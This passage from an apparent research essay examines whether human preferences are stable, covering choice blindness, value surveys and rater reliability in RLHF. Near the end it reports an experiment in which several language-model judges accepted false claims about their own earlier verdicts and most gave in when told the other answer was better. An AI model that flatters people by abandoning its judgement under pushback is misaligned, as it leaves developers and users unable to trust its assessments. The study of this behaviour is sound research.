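A similar mistake can arise in experiments that use only choices. In 2007, Egan, Santos and Bloom let four-year-olds choose between two stickers that they had rated equally, then offered them the rejected sticker and a third one with the same rating. The children picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, which looked like evidence that rejecting it had made them like it less. Chen and Risen explain why 50% was the wrong benchmark. Call the stickers A, B and C, and suppose a child chooses A over B. Of the six possible orders of preference, three put A above B: ABC, ACB and CAB. C comes before B in two of these three, so a child whose preferences never change should pick B about a third of the time, which is close to the 37% observed.

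### What remains after the correction

To measure whether choosing changes preferences, researchers have to separate that effect from what a choice reveals about existing preferences. Chen and Risen did this by changing the order of the tasks. Participants ranked 15 art prints, then half of them chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before ranking all the prints again. The other half did the second ranking first and made the choice afterwards. Their choice could not have influenced their second ranking, so any spreading in their rankings had to come from what the choice revealed about their existing preferences.

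Among the 80 participants in the first experiment, the average spread was 2.20 places for those who chose before re-ranking and 1.75 for those who chose afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the apparent effect was therefore present before anyone had chosen. Participants had made a dozen choices and knew they would receive only one of the chosen posters, which may have given them little to feel uneasy about. In a second experiment, 100 participants knew they would receive the print they chose. The average spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before re-ranking and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards, a larger difference but still just short of significance (p = .06).

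Another solution is to make sure that the choice can't reveal existing preferences. In a 2010 experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, participants saw nonsense strings of letters for two thousandths of a second and believed they were choosing between holiday destinations. They later raised their ratings of the destinations they thought they had picked, but showed no such change when a computer had made the choice.

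Izuma and Murayama combined the four studies that properly corrected for the artefact and found an effect of d = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected studies. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49) and found no sign that publication bias explained it. Their estimate is about a third smaller than the uncorrected one, but the remaining effect looks real.

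Some careful tests have found no evidence that choosing changes preferences. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment that asked participants to compare the items directly and found no change after they chose. *Does choice change preferences?* describes a large preregistered experiment that used real money and effectively randomised people's first choices without deceiving them. It also found no support for the effect. However, its options were gambles with stated odds and prizes, which leave people less room to revise their opinions than two Impressionist posters would.

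There is little good evidence on how long the effect lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two older experiments with conflicting results. In one, the shift in book ratings held steady for 30 minutes, while in the other, the shift in job ratings had disappeared after 90 minutes. Both experiments used the uncorrected method. A later study followed people for three years and included a corrected comparison, but Izuma and Murayama note that it reported no significant difference between the two conditions at the end. The same participants made both sets of choices, but they made the comparison choices three years after the original ones, so the amount of noise may have differed.

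### Choices that people did not make

The blind-choice experiment made people falsely believe they had made a choice. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues misled people about which option they had chosen. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. On a few of these trials, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

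Participants caught at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, these explanations did not differ significantly from explanations of real choices in how certain, specific or emotional they were. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* infers from such results that people may be much less able to explain their choices accurately than is commonly believed.

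A participant who misses a swap may have liked both faces about equally, forgotten which one she picked, or trusted the experimenter more than her own memory, so a missed swap doesn't show that her preference changed. To test whether preferences changed, Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2014 and had participants choose between the same pairs again. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. In the second round, they chose the originally rejected face more often if the experimenters had passed it off as their choice, and they rated it as more attractive when they saw it alone.

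The artefact in Brehm's method cannot explain this result. A participant's original choice is evidence that she preferred the face she picked, so if her preferences were fixed and her choices noisy, we would expect her to pick it again. Instead, her later choices moved towards the face she had rejected.

People also often fail to notice when their answers to a political survey have been altered. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), researchers asked Swedes during a general election how they intended to vote, and surveyed them on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The researchers secretly altered the answers to fit the opposite side, then asked participants to explain them. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted an overall score that placed them in the other camp. When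 asked again how they would vote, up to 48% were open to switching coalition, compared with about 10% in ordinary polls. Some may have answered mainly to seem consistent, though, because they had just spent several minutes defending the other side's policies.

Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether the change lasts, in experiments with 140 and 232 people. Participants corrected about half of the false answers. A week later, their attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for the altered position than among those who had only confirmed it. Politeness during the session alone would not explain a shift that lasts a week, but the result does not show that anyone would vote differently months later. *Depolarizing American voters* claims only that voters who received false feedback making their survey answers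 look more moderate saw themselves as more open to the other candidate "at least momentarily".

### How one answer affects the next

A system that learns from feedback often asks the same person many times. The experiments on choice raise two problems for inferring their preferences from the answers, and the two problems require opposite corrections.

One is that an apparent change in preference can be an illusion. Suppose a music service finds that users rate songs more highly after choosing them over other songs with the same rating. As with the toasters, this would happen even if choosing had no effect, because users choose the songs they already liked better. To measure the real effect, the service would need to compare these users with others who rated the songs twice before choosing, or find songs that users had "chosen" for reasons unrelated to their taste.

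Asking people to choose can also create the preference that their later answers seem to confirm. A developer might ask people the same question twice and treat a repeated answer as evidence that they had a preference all along. Suppose someone has no preference between two chatbot answers and picks one at random, and that picking it raises her chance of picking it again from 50% to 60%. The 60% is invented, but a modest effect of choosing could be this large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model fitted to her later choices would score the answer she first picked about 0.4 higher than the other. The model would predict her later choices correctly, but it would have learned a preference she didn't have before the developer asked.

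A developer might try to avoid this by asking people for reasons, hoping they will think harder and report what they really want. Strandberg's results suggest that this could make the problem worse when the recorded answer is wrong, since people who argued for a false answer moved further towards it. *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, which used a similar trick on a survey of moral opinions, raises the question of what surveys measure if people will defend the opposite of what they have just said. For feedback, part of the answer is that asking about a preference can change it as well as measure it.

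## Which preferences resist change

Most of the preferences that psychologists shifted in these experiments were for things people had just encountered or hardly cared about. People also have decades-old preferences about how to live, how much risk to take, or whom to love. To find out whether these change, researchers mostly ask the same people the same questions years apart.

### Kinds of stability

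Suppose three colleagues rate the importance of adventure at 8, 6 and 4 out of 10, and ten years later at 6, 4 and 2. Their order is the same, so the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1. Psychologists call this rank-order stability. But their average rating has fallen by two points. If the ratings had instead gone from 8, 6 and 4 to 4, 6 and 8, the average would have stayed the same while the order reversed, giving a correlation of −1.

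Neither measure shows how well a preference resists deliberate attempts to change it, because a preference can last for decades simply because no one has tried to change it.

### Values over twelve years

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts human values into ten broad types, such as security, benevolence, hedonism and power. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020 to measure nine of these types. The participants were between 16 and 84 at the start.

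For rank order, the average correlation was 0.53 between surveys one to three years apart and 0.44 over the full twelve years. The twelve-year figure was 0.47 for baby boomers and 0.34 for millennials, the youngest group. Levels also changed mainly among millennials, who came to care less about stimulation and power and more about security and self-direction. The median correlation between how a person ordered the nine values by importance in 2008 and in 2020 was 0.70, and again it was lowest for millennials, at 0.51.

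The correlation was 0.53 for the two surveys one year apart and also 0.53 for the last two, which were three years apart. That seems low for a person's guiding principles, but if values were changing fast enough to bring the correlation down to 0.53 in one year, it should have been much lower after three. Most of the shortfall must come from something that doesn't build up over time, most likely measurement error.

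### How noise lowers a correlation

Suppose half of a group truly values adventure at 6 out of 10 and the other half at 4. Each time they fill in a survey, mood and careless reading add or subtract one point at random, so people at 6 answer 7 or 5, and people at 4 answer 5 or 3. Everyone's true value is one point from the average of 5, which gives a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 1 as well. If nobody changes, the correlation between two surveys is

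true variance / (true variance + noise variance) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

This fraction is the reliability of the survey. Now suppose one in ten people in each half really switches to the other level between surveys. The correlation between their true values falls from 1 to 0.8, and the observed correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Someone who took 0.4 as a measure of change would think most people's values had changed, when 90% had kept theirs. Dividing 0.4 by the reliability of 0.5 gives the true correlation of 0.8.

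Applying the same correction roughly to the Dutch data, taking 0.53 as the reliability, gives a twelve-year correlation between people's true values of about 0.44 / 0.53 = 0.83. This is probably a little too high, because some values must really have changed between neighbouring surveys, but it suggests far more stability than 0.44 does.

Short questionnaires are especially noisy. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, built value scales for a public Dutch panel with only one or two questions each for self-direction, stimulation, hedonism and security. Noise also depends on how researchers ask. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (2026) tested people's life values twice within minutes, too short a time for the values themselves to change much. People were more consistent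 when they picked the most and least important values from a set than when they ranked them.

Studies that pool values into four broad groups report higher correlations. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, the correlations between two surveys were 0.71 to 0.78, and average levels moved by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. Stability also varies with age. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed Germans who were about 21 in 1990. For conservation values, such as tradition and security, the correlation between successive surveys rose from 0.46 at the start to 0.72 by their mid to late forties.

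### What people say about risk and what they choose

Psychologists usually measure appetite for risk by asking people how willing they are to take risks, or how often they do risky things such as smoking. Economists more often have people choose between lotteries, sometimes for real money. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches using 358 measures, data from 579,114 people, and a model that separates random error from real change.

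The average reliability was 0.61 for stated willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reported frequency of risk-taking and 0.25 for choices in behavioural tasks. At a reliability of 0.25, the noise has three times the variance of the true differences between people. Even if nobody's appetite for risk changed, the retest correlation would be about 0.25, far below the 0.8 that *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) gives as a standard for a reliable measure. Real change over time followed a similar pattern for all three kinds of measure, so the choices appear less stable mainly because the tasks are noisier.

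The correlation between one approach and another was only about 0.1 or less. Noise does not explain this disagreement, since differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. The measures probably capture different things. For example, a person's choice between lotteries may depend on how well she handles numbers, and how often she drives dangerously depends partly on whether she owns a car.

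This casts some doubt on the idea that choices reveal preferences better than words do, but behaviour isn't always a poor guide. Reported smoking had a reliability of 0.91, higher than any kind of stated willingness. As Bagaïni and colleagues expected, measures with several items were also more reliable than measures with one. A video app that records thousands of clicks from one person can average out much of the noise in each click. But averaging can't remove the app's own influence, which may push many of those clicks in the same direction.

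### Whether attitudes settle

Two people can change their answers equally often, one because she has adopted a lasting new view and the other because she wavers around a view she has held for years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to distinguish these two patterns using 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Each person answered the questions three times over four years.

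If people update their views and keep the new ones, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If they waver around a settled view, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. The researchers fitted the formula

expected third answer = a + b × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here b measures how predictable people are overall, and φ (phi) measures how the prediction is split between the two earlier answers. Settled views give a φ of 0.5, and lasting change moves φ towards 1.

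Kiley and Vaisey analyzed answers to a survey question about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first survey and the second. If all 257 had been wavering, about half of them, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third survey. Instead 147 did, which Kiley and Vaisey treat as evidence of lasting change in about 18 people. This is probably an undercount, because some people who really changed their minds would be among the 129. If everyone who really changed kept the new answer and half of the rest repeated it by chance, then 37 people changed (37 + 220/2 = 147), which is still under 2% of the sample.

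About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and the researchers estimate that no more than 5% of people showed lasting change on any question. On some questions, such as political ideology, the signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30. The study measures change relative to other people. It can miss a shift of the same size and direction in everyone, because the constant a absorbs it. Noisy answers also push φ towards 0.5, which makes views look more settled than they are.

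Four years may also be too short to detect steady change. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used longer panels, and for 297 of 428 questions the best-fitting model was one in which each person drifts steadily in their own direction. But the two studies disagree less than they seem to, because this drift was small. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues note in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that it averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They analysed 609 questions from five countries and set aside random fluctuation. Change during the survey period accounted for a median of 9% of the remaining variation in answers, and lasting differences between people accounted for the rest. Those differences include the effects of any changes before the surveys began, so they don't show that views are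 fixed in childhood.

The exceptions include all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting change in years when Barack Obama and other leading politicians came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Many Americans had long held views on the subject and cared about it. National opinion on legalising marijuana also changed a great deal, but Kiley and Vaisey found that this was mostly because younger people replaced older ones. Changes in party membership and churchgoing were more durable than changes in private opinions, perhaps because friends and institutions help sustain new habits.

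### A deliberate attempt that failed

None of these surveys involved an attempt to change anyone. The most extreme test of resistance is therapists' attempt, mainly in the 1960s and 1970s, to change people's sexual orientation by conditioning. They gave patients electric shocks or drugs that caused nausea, or had them snap an elastic band against the wrist when same-sex images or thoughts aroused them (Medical Xpress, 2009). The principle was the same as in pairing a brand with an unpleasant photograph, but the stimuli were far stronger.

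An American Psychological Association task force reviewed research published between 1960 and 2007 on efforts to change sexual orientation and concluded that lasting change was uncommon (*Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation*, 2009). Participants in the better early studies continued to feel same-sex attraction. Some showed less physical arousal to sexual stimuli, but there was little strong evidence that changes in the laboratory carried over into daily life. Some patients lost sexual feeling altogether or became depressed, anxious or suicidal, and many dropped out. The task force stressed that same-sex attraction is a normal variant of human sexuality and not a disorder.

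Later reviewers reached similar conclusions. *The response of mental health professionals to clients seeking help* (2009), a British study of therapists, found no published evidence that treatment could change a person's orientation from homosexual to heterosexual. A newer research review, which the UK government supplemented with *An assessment of the evidence on conversion therapy* (2021), also found no robust evidence that conversion therapy works.

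The main dissenting evidence is self-reported. Sullins (2024), in *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change*, surveyed 72 very religious men who had completed efforts to change their orientation, and 32% reported a shift from mainly homosexual to mainly heterosexual attraction. The men were a convenience sample and had strong reasons to believe they had changed, so the study can't distinguish a changed attraction from a changed report. Sullins (2026), in *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects*, questioned 183 people who had all reported some change, so the study can't show how often therapy succeeds.

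The case against these treatments is also based on few good experiments. *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination* (2026) notes that the near-consensus among professional bodies has led many people to think the research is conclusive. The task force found only one early experiment that compared treated people with untreated ones. Still, if aversive conditioning could reliably redirect attraction, decades of determined attempts should have produced clearer evidence.

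Other important preferences may be less resistant than sexual orientation, which people probably don't acquire in the way they acquire a political opinion or a favourite composer. Still, the case shows that an underlying preference can survive intense conditioning even when the patient wants the conditioning to work.

### The economists' reply

Some economists would deny that even the soft-drink experiments changed anyone's tastes. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They worried that "her tastes changed" can explain any behaviour, and so explains nothing. They preferred to explain behaviour by changes in prices, income, information, skill or habit.

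Stigler and Becker could treat tastes as stable because they defined them very broadly. In their account, people want basic things, such as musical enjoyment or health, and use goods, time and skill to produce them. They don't have a taste for a particular record or drink. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an hour of opera gives a beginner 2 units of musical enjoyment. After years of listening she understands it better, and an hour gives her 4. Each unit now takes her 15 minutes instead of 30, so she listens more, although she wants musical enjoyment no more than before. This is how Stigler and Becker explain why exposure to good music increases people's appetite for it.

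Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* objects that we would ordinarily say someone's tastes have changed if she liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year. Stigler and Becker could accept that she now picks vanilla, but they would ask what she has learned about vanilla, or what habits she has formed, that makes it a better way to get what she always wanted.

Their account might explain conditioning as follows. A woman sees an unfamiliar soft drink beside photographs of athletes and comes to prefer it to the drink she used to buy. She wants health and refreshment as much as before, but she now believes, perhaps falsely, that this drink is healthy. The rival explanation is that the pairing made her like the drink itself, whatever she believes about it. Both explanations predict that she will buy it.

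A researcher could separate them by telling her that a computer had matched the drinks and photographs at random. If she accepts this and her liking came from a belief about the drink, the liking should mostly disappear. A stricter test would use a written description instead of photographs to give a second group the same beliefs about the drink. If both groups believe the same things but the first likes the drink more, the pairing affected their liking in a way that those beliefs can't explain.

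The snack experiments are hard to explain by information alone, because people learn nothing about how a snack tastes from hearing a tone. Tastes may have stayed fixed while the training created a habit of looking at the cued snacks, but researchers can test this only if they measure the habit or skill separately from the choices it is meant to explain. Otherwise, any liking that outlasts the information could be called a habit, and no result could count against fixed tastes.

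This dispute matters less for learning from feedback than for judging whether the woman is better off. On either description, she now prefers a different drink, so a company that took her purchases as a fixed signal would be wrong. If her basic tastes are fixed, they provide a standard for judging the new drink, and an advertisement that misled her about its health benefits has made her worse off by that standard. If the pairing changed what she likes for its own sake, that standard may no longer settle whether she is better off.

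### What makes a preference easier to move

Novelty has the clearest effect on how easily a preference changes. People's liking for invented brands and unfamiliar patterns shifts after a few minutes of repetition or of pairing with things they already like or dislike, while views that adults have held for years mostly return to where they were. Prior experience probably explains much of this difference, since one more encounter adds little to thousands of earlier ones. It would also explain why values and attitudes tend to settle as people leave their twenties.

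It is harder to tell whether importance protects a preference, because people usually have more experience with what matters to them. Attempts to condition people's feelings about their own bodies have mostly failed, which fits the idea that it does. The change in views on gay rights counts against it, since the attention the issue received seems to have made people more willing to reconsider. But those people also had arguments and the example of others to respond to, and people who resist conditioning may still be persuaded by reasons.

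More conditioning or exposure doesn't reliably change preferences more. The effect of pairing levels off, liking can fall again after many exposures, and the most severe conditioning that therapists tried left attraction largely in place. But laboratory training usually lasts less than an hour, and no experiment described so far comes close to years of daily feed use. The closest evidence is from the families who moved between states, whose brand preferences changed only over decades.

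The laboratory studies therefore support claims about weak and new preferences much better than claims about values, because they measured how much people liked a drink, a face or a snack, not the standards by which people judge their lives. Values can change, and Leijen and colleagues cite short-term experiments and research on people who had become parents, emigrated or lived through an earthquake. Their own survey found only modest change in older adults from 2008 to 2020, when social media use was spreading. This is some evidence against large effects of social media on values, but the study had no comparison group that stayed offline, and the young people whose values changed most were also going through the usual upheavals of early adulthood.

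## Whether a rater's label records a standing preference

Companies often pay people to compare or score chatbot answers. Usually nobody is trying to change these raters' tastes, but their labels may still not record a standing preference. A rater has to respond to every item, including ones she has never thought about, and the developer receives the same kind of label whether she already had a view, formed one on the spot or had none.

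### Answers without a settled view

Survey researchers studied this problem long before AI developers faced it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers at one time poorly predicted their answers at another. Ghafouri and colleagues describe his finding as a sign that many respondents had no stable attitude to measure and had given "non-attitudes", perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

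A low correlation between a person's repeated answers can't by itself establish that they have no standing preference, since noisy reporting of a real one could also produce it. Over many repeats, someone who reports a real view carelessly would still give one answer more often than the other, while someone with no view would not. Researchers can rarely ask often enough to check, so they look for other signs of non-attitudes, which are answers given without a real view. Such answers don't predict behaviour or fit with the person's related opinions, and the pattern of answers changes a great deal when a survey offers "don't know" as an option.

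When a preference is constructed, a person's answer depends on which considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this idea in 1995. One of its best-known illustrations is the preference reversal, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein had reported in 1971. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another offers a 20% chance of $45. Each pays $9 on average. Many people pick the first bet when asked to choose, but put a higher price on the second when they value each bet separately. One explanation is that people pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the prize when pricing.

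Someone like this may answer each question the same way every time. A developer who recorded her answers correctly would still conclude from comparisons that she prefers the first bet, but from numerical ratings that she prefers the second.

### Testing labels for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine the labels. They distinguish non-attitudes, constructed preferences, genuine preferences (which may still be loosely formed), and measurement artefacts, which arise when a rater misreads the task. They would leave non-attitudes out of training, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix tasks that confuse people.

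To tell these apart, they propose testing whether a rater is consistent. A rater can score the same item on two occasions, see the same request reworded, see two answers with their order swapped, or score several items that bear on the same value. Scores that change over time suggest a non-attitude, and scores that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference.

The tests do not detect differences in how raters interpret a criterion. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and both will look perfectly reliable. A rater with no preference will also pass if they answer consistently, for example by giving every greeting the same score.

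Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one rater had scored the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these cases by hand.

| Kind of response | Cases | An example from PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
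| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but loosely formed preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these cases, but this doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general, because the researchers picked the cases for being inconsistent. The sorting also depended on their judgement of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but the type of content was one of their criteria. The inconsistency may also have ordinary explanations, since a rater might reasonably give the same greeting a lower score when it appears beside a warmer one.

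For the wording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful). They identified three pairs of requests that, in their judgement, asked for the same thing in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other version.

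No rater scored identical wording twice, so these figures don't show how much scores vary through ordinary carelessness. The averages help a little. For two questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were nearly equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, because the differences ran in both directions and largely cancelled out. For the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Either the wording shifted many raters' scores in the same direction, or the raters saw a real difference between requests that the researchers considered equivalent.

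Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. They expect most of the instability on matters such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support. The PluriHarms requests were also unusually difficult, because Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases and aimed to take 64% of the requests from the middle three of eleven levels of harmfulness.

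The same dataset contains some evidence that the ratings are not arbitrary. Li and colleagues found that AI safety models predicted people's ratings better when adapted to each person's own judgements, which would be hard to explain if most ratings were guesses. This doesn't prove that people had a view on each request, though, since adapting a model to someone who scores everything high would also make her ratings easier to predict.

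### What happens when developers drop inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. This suggests that a chatbot's safety training could depend heavily on labels that reflect no real preference.

However, "inconsistent" has a different meaning in this analysis. With no repeated requests to compare, the researchers measured how widely a rater's scores varied among requests on the same theme, such as privacy:

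inconsistency = variance of her scores within a theme / expected variance in random sets of her scores

A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme barely helps predict how a rater will score a request, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But a rater can also have a high ratio because she distinguishes between requests on the same theme. Suppose one rater gives 5 to a question about how schools store grades and 90 to a request for a particular pupil's home address, while another judges by topic and gives both 80. Each might repeat her scores exactly if asked again, but the first would look less consistent on this theme. Dropping raters with high ratios could therefore remove some of the most careful ones.

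The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency goes with more permissive judgements rather than being symmetric noise. Filtering out the less consistent raters would therefore make verdicts stricter, whether or not those raters had real preferences.

The 18.6% is also uncertain. In an appendix, the researchers describe simulated panels of five raters, with a score of 50 as the threshold for harmful. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of 150 requests (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure may combine the two counts, which total 28 (18.7%), but only the first measures the effect of a developer dropping the inconsistent raters.

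Even 11% would matter for a safety system, but a modest change in the raters will reverse many verdicts in a set full of borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering produces a better reward model.

### Raters who defend an answer they rejected

The choice blindness experiments swapped photographs and survey answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) did the same with the kind of comparison developers use in RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed an answer as the rater's choice and asked for a reason. On four of these ten pages, it was the answer the rater had rejected. The raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

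Wu presents this as a challenge to the assumption that raters' preferences reflect stable internal states, but failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the original label was wrong. A developer records the label when the rater clicks, before any swap. The rater might have picked the better answer for a good reason, then failed to notice half a minute later that the page was showing the other one. The page had no reminder of the alternative, and she had no reason to expect a trick. To show that her label was unreliable, Wu would have had to give her the same comparison again without a swap, which Wu leaves to future work.

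The raters' explanations also suggest that their original choice still influenced many of them. In 69 of the 200 swaps, the reasons fitted the answer the rater had chosen, even though the other was on the screen. In 42 cases, about a fifth, the reasons fitted the substitute, which suggests that the rater had clearly adopted it. In another 71, the reasons were too vague to match either answer. Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks, so the counts are approximate.

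A less dramatic result is better evidence that the labels are unreliable. Wu's raters agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time. If every rater independently had a two-in-three chance of picking the better answer, any two of them would agree (2/3)² + (1/3)², or about 56%, of the time. But raters with steady, differing preferences could produce the same figure, so we can't tell from this result either whether individual raters waver or simply disagree with each other.

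Some developers use language models as judges in place of people. Wu gave fifteen models 200 pairs each, had them choose and explain their choices, and then calmly told them they had made the opposite choice. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the models had given only their choice, so they had no reasons to refer back to, four accepted the claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still rejected nearly every false claim.

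Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer was much better, the median model gave in 91% of the time. This disagreement also came after the first verdict, so it would not affect a judge that gives one verdict and receives no reply. It is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve a model's judgements by discussing them with it. The models tested included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and newer judges may behave differently.

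### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Raters must sometimes record the opposite of what they prefer, if only by clicking the wrong button. Let p be the share of labels that would favour answer A if everyone reported her preference correctly, and let e be the chance that a label flips. The developer then sees A win with probability

observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

If 75% of raters truly prefer answer A and 20% of labels are flipped at random, 65% of the labels will favor A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores falls from ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 to ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. Answer A still scores higher, as does any answer that a majority truly prefers, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

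This accounts for much of what Wu found in a third experiment, on reward models. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, swapped a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels, and trained reward models on the result. Swapping about 16% of the labels for a small model, and 33% for a larger one, halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers. For a 75% preference, the formula predicts that the gap halves at 23%, which is between the two.

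Pairwise accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, changed little. In the small model it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption and 4.5 points at 30%. Wu warns that developers who watch only accuracy will miss the damage. They would miss the damage to the gap between the two answers' scores, but random flips mostly don't change which answer scores higher, and accuracy depends only on that.

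Smaller gaps still matter because developers usually weigh the reward against a penalty for changing the chatbot too much, so weaker rewards change it less. Multiplying every score by a constant would only partly fix this, since flips shrink the gaps for strong preferences by a larger percentage than the gaps for weak ones. With e at 0.2, a 95% preference looks like a 77% preference, and its gap falls by 59%, from 2.94 to 1.21. The gap for a 75% preference falls by 44%.

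A developer who knows e can reverse the formula, and one way to estimate e is to repeat some items. If each label flips independently, a rater with a fixed preference will contradict herself on a repeated pair with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 32% when e is 0.2. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, which would correspond to flip rates of roughly 3% to 11%. Those rates are below the ones at which Wu's gaps halved, though choosing a kidney recipient is a very different task from comparing chatbot answers.

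Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then judged the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The picks from the model trained with half the labels flipped were no better than random. This had to happen, because when e is 0.5 the observed share is 0.5 whatever people prefer. But that model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew. The highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of four even if the scores are meaningless, so a developer can't take a rising score as evidence of better answers.

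Shifting labels in one direction is worse than flipping them at random, because it can change which answer wins. Suppose 45% of raters truly prefer A and 55% prefer B, but A is longer, and one in five of those who prefer B picks A because its length makes it look thorough. A's observed share is then 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.56, so the reward model learns that A is better. If 20% of all labels had flipped at random instead, A's share would have been 0.47, and B would have won. Collecting more labels would make the developer more confident in either result, even though the first is wrong.

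The distinction is less clear in a real reward model. As Wu flipped more labels at random, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Random flips don't favour long answers, so the reward model probably relied more on length as the labels carried less information about quality.

Wu also flipped the 30% of labels on the closest comparisons, which nearly destroyed the signal. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Raters probably do waver most over close comparisons, but a rater choosing at random would reverse only about half of those labels. Wu reversed all of them, which is closer to a directed shift than to indecision.

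### Teaching people how to answer

If the question and the instructions affect raters' labels, a developer could choose both to make the labels fit the formula used to learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A van typically loses a point for each move, gains a point for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After learning the rules, participants compared pairs of short routes.

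Someone could judge a route by the points earned so far, or by the highest final score still possible after it. A detour to collect coins may look better by the first rule and worse by the second. A learning system that assumes the wrong rule will draw the wrong conclusions about what people want. In one experiment, researchers trained some participants to use the first rule and others to use the second, and compared them with people who had learned only the game.

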